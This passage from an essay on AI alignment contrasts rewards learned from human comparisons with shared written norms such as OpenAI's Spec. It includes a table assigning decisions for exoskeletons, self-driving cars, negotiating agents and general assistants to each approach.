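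The Spec is a norm for a role, as Tan and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI wrote it without negotiating it with the people it affects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the Spec strikes, which is consultation rather than agreement. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Models must still be trained to follow a written standard, and that training may still depend on comparisons, with all their faults.

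### Which machines can rely on a learned reward?

Tan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. The person who gives the feedback should also bear most of the consequences. An exoskeleton's gait meets both conditions. Overtaking a cyclist is also a narrow task, but it doesn't meet the second condition.

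| Machine | A learned reward can set | A shared norm should set |
|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton | The gait, within a stable range | When treatment goals may override comfort |
| Self-driving car | Smoothness and choice of route | Room for cyclists, and when to give way |
| Negotiating agent | Which terms matter most to the principal | Which bluffs are acceptable |
| General assistant | Tone, format and level of detail | Honesty, harm to others and influence on the user |

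The right-hand column matters more as a machine becomes more general, because a more general machine affects more people and faces more choices that its users have never considered. A reward learned from judgements about one kind of task is also a poor guide to another. For example, raters' preference for concise answers to coding questions doesn't show how a machine should talk to someone who is grieving.

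A single decision can draw on both columns. In German towns, the law requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist. A car could treat that as a fixed minimum and use its passenger's comparisons to decide how much more room to leave, if any.
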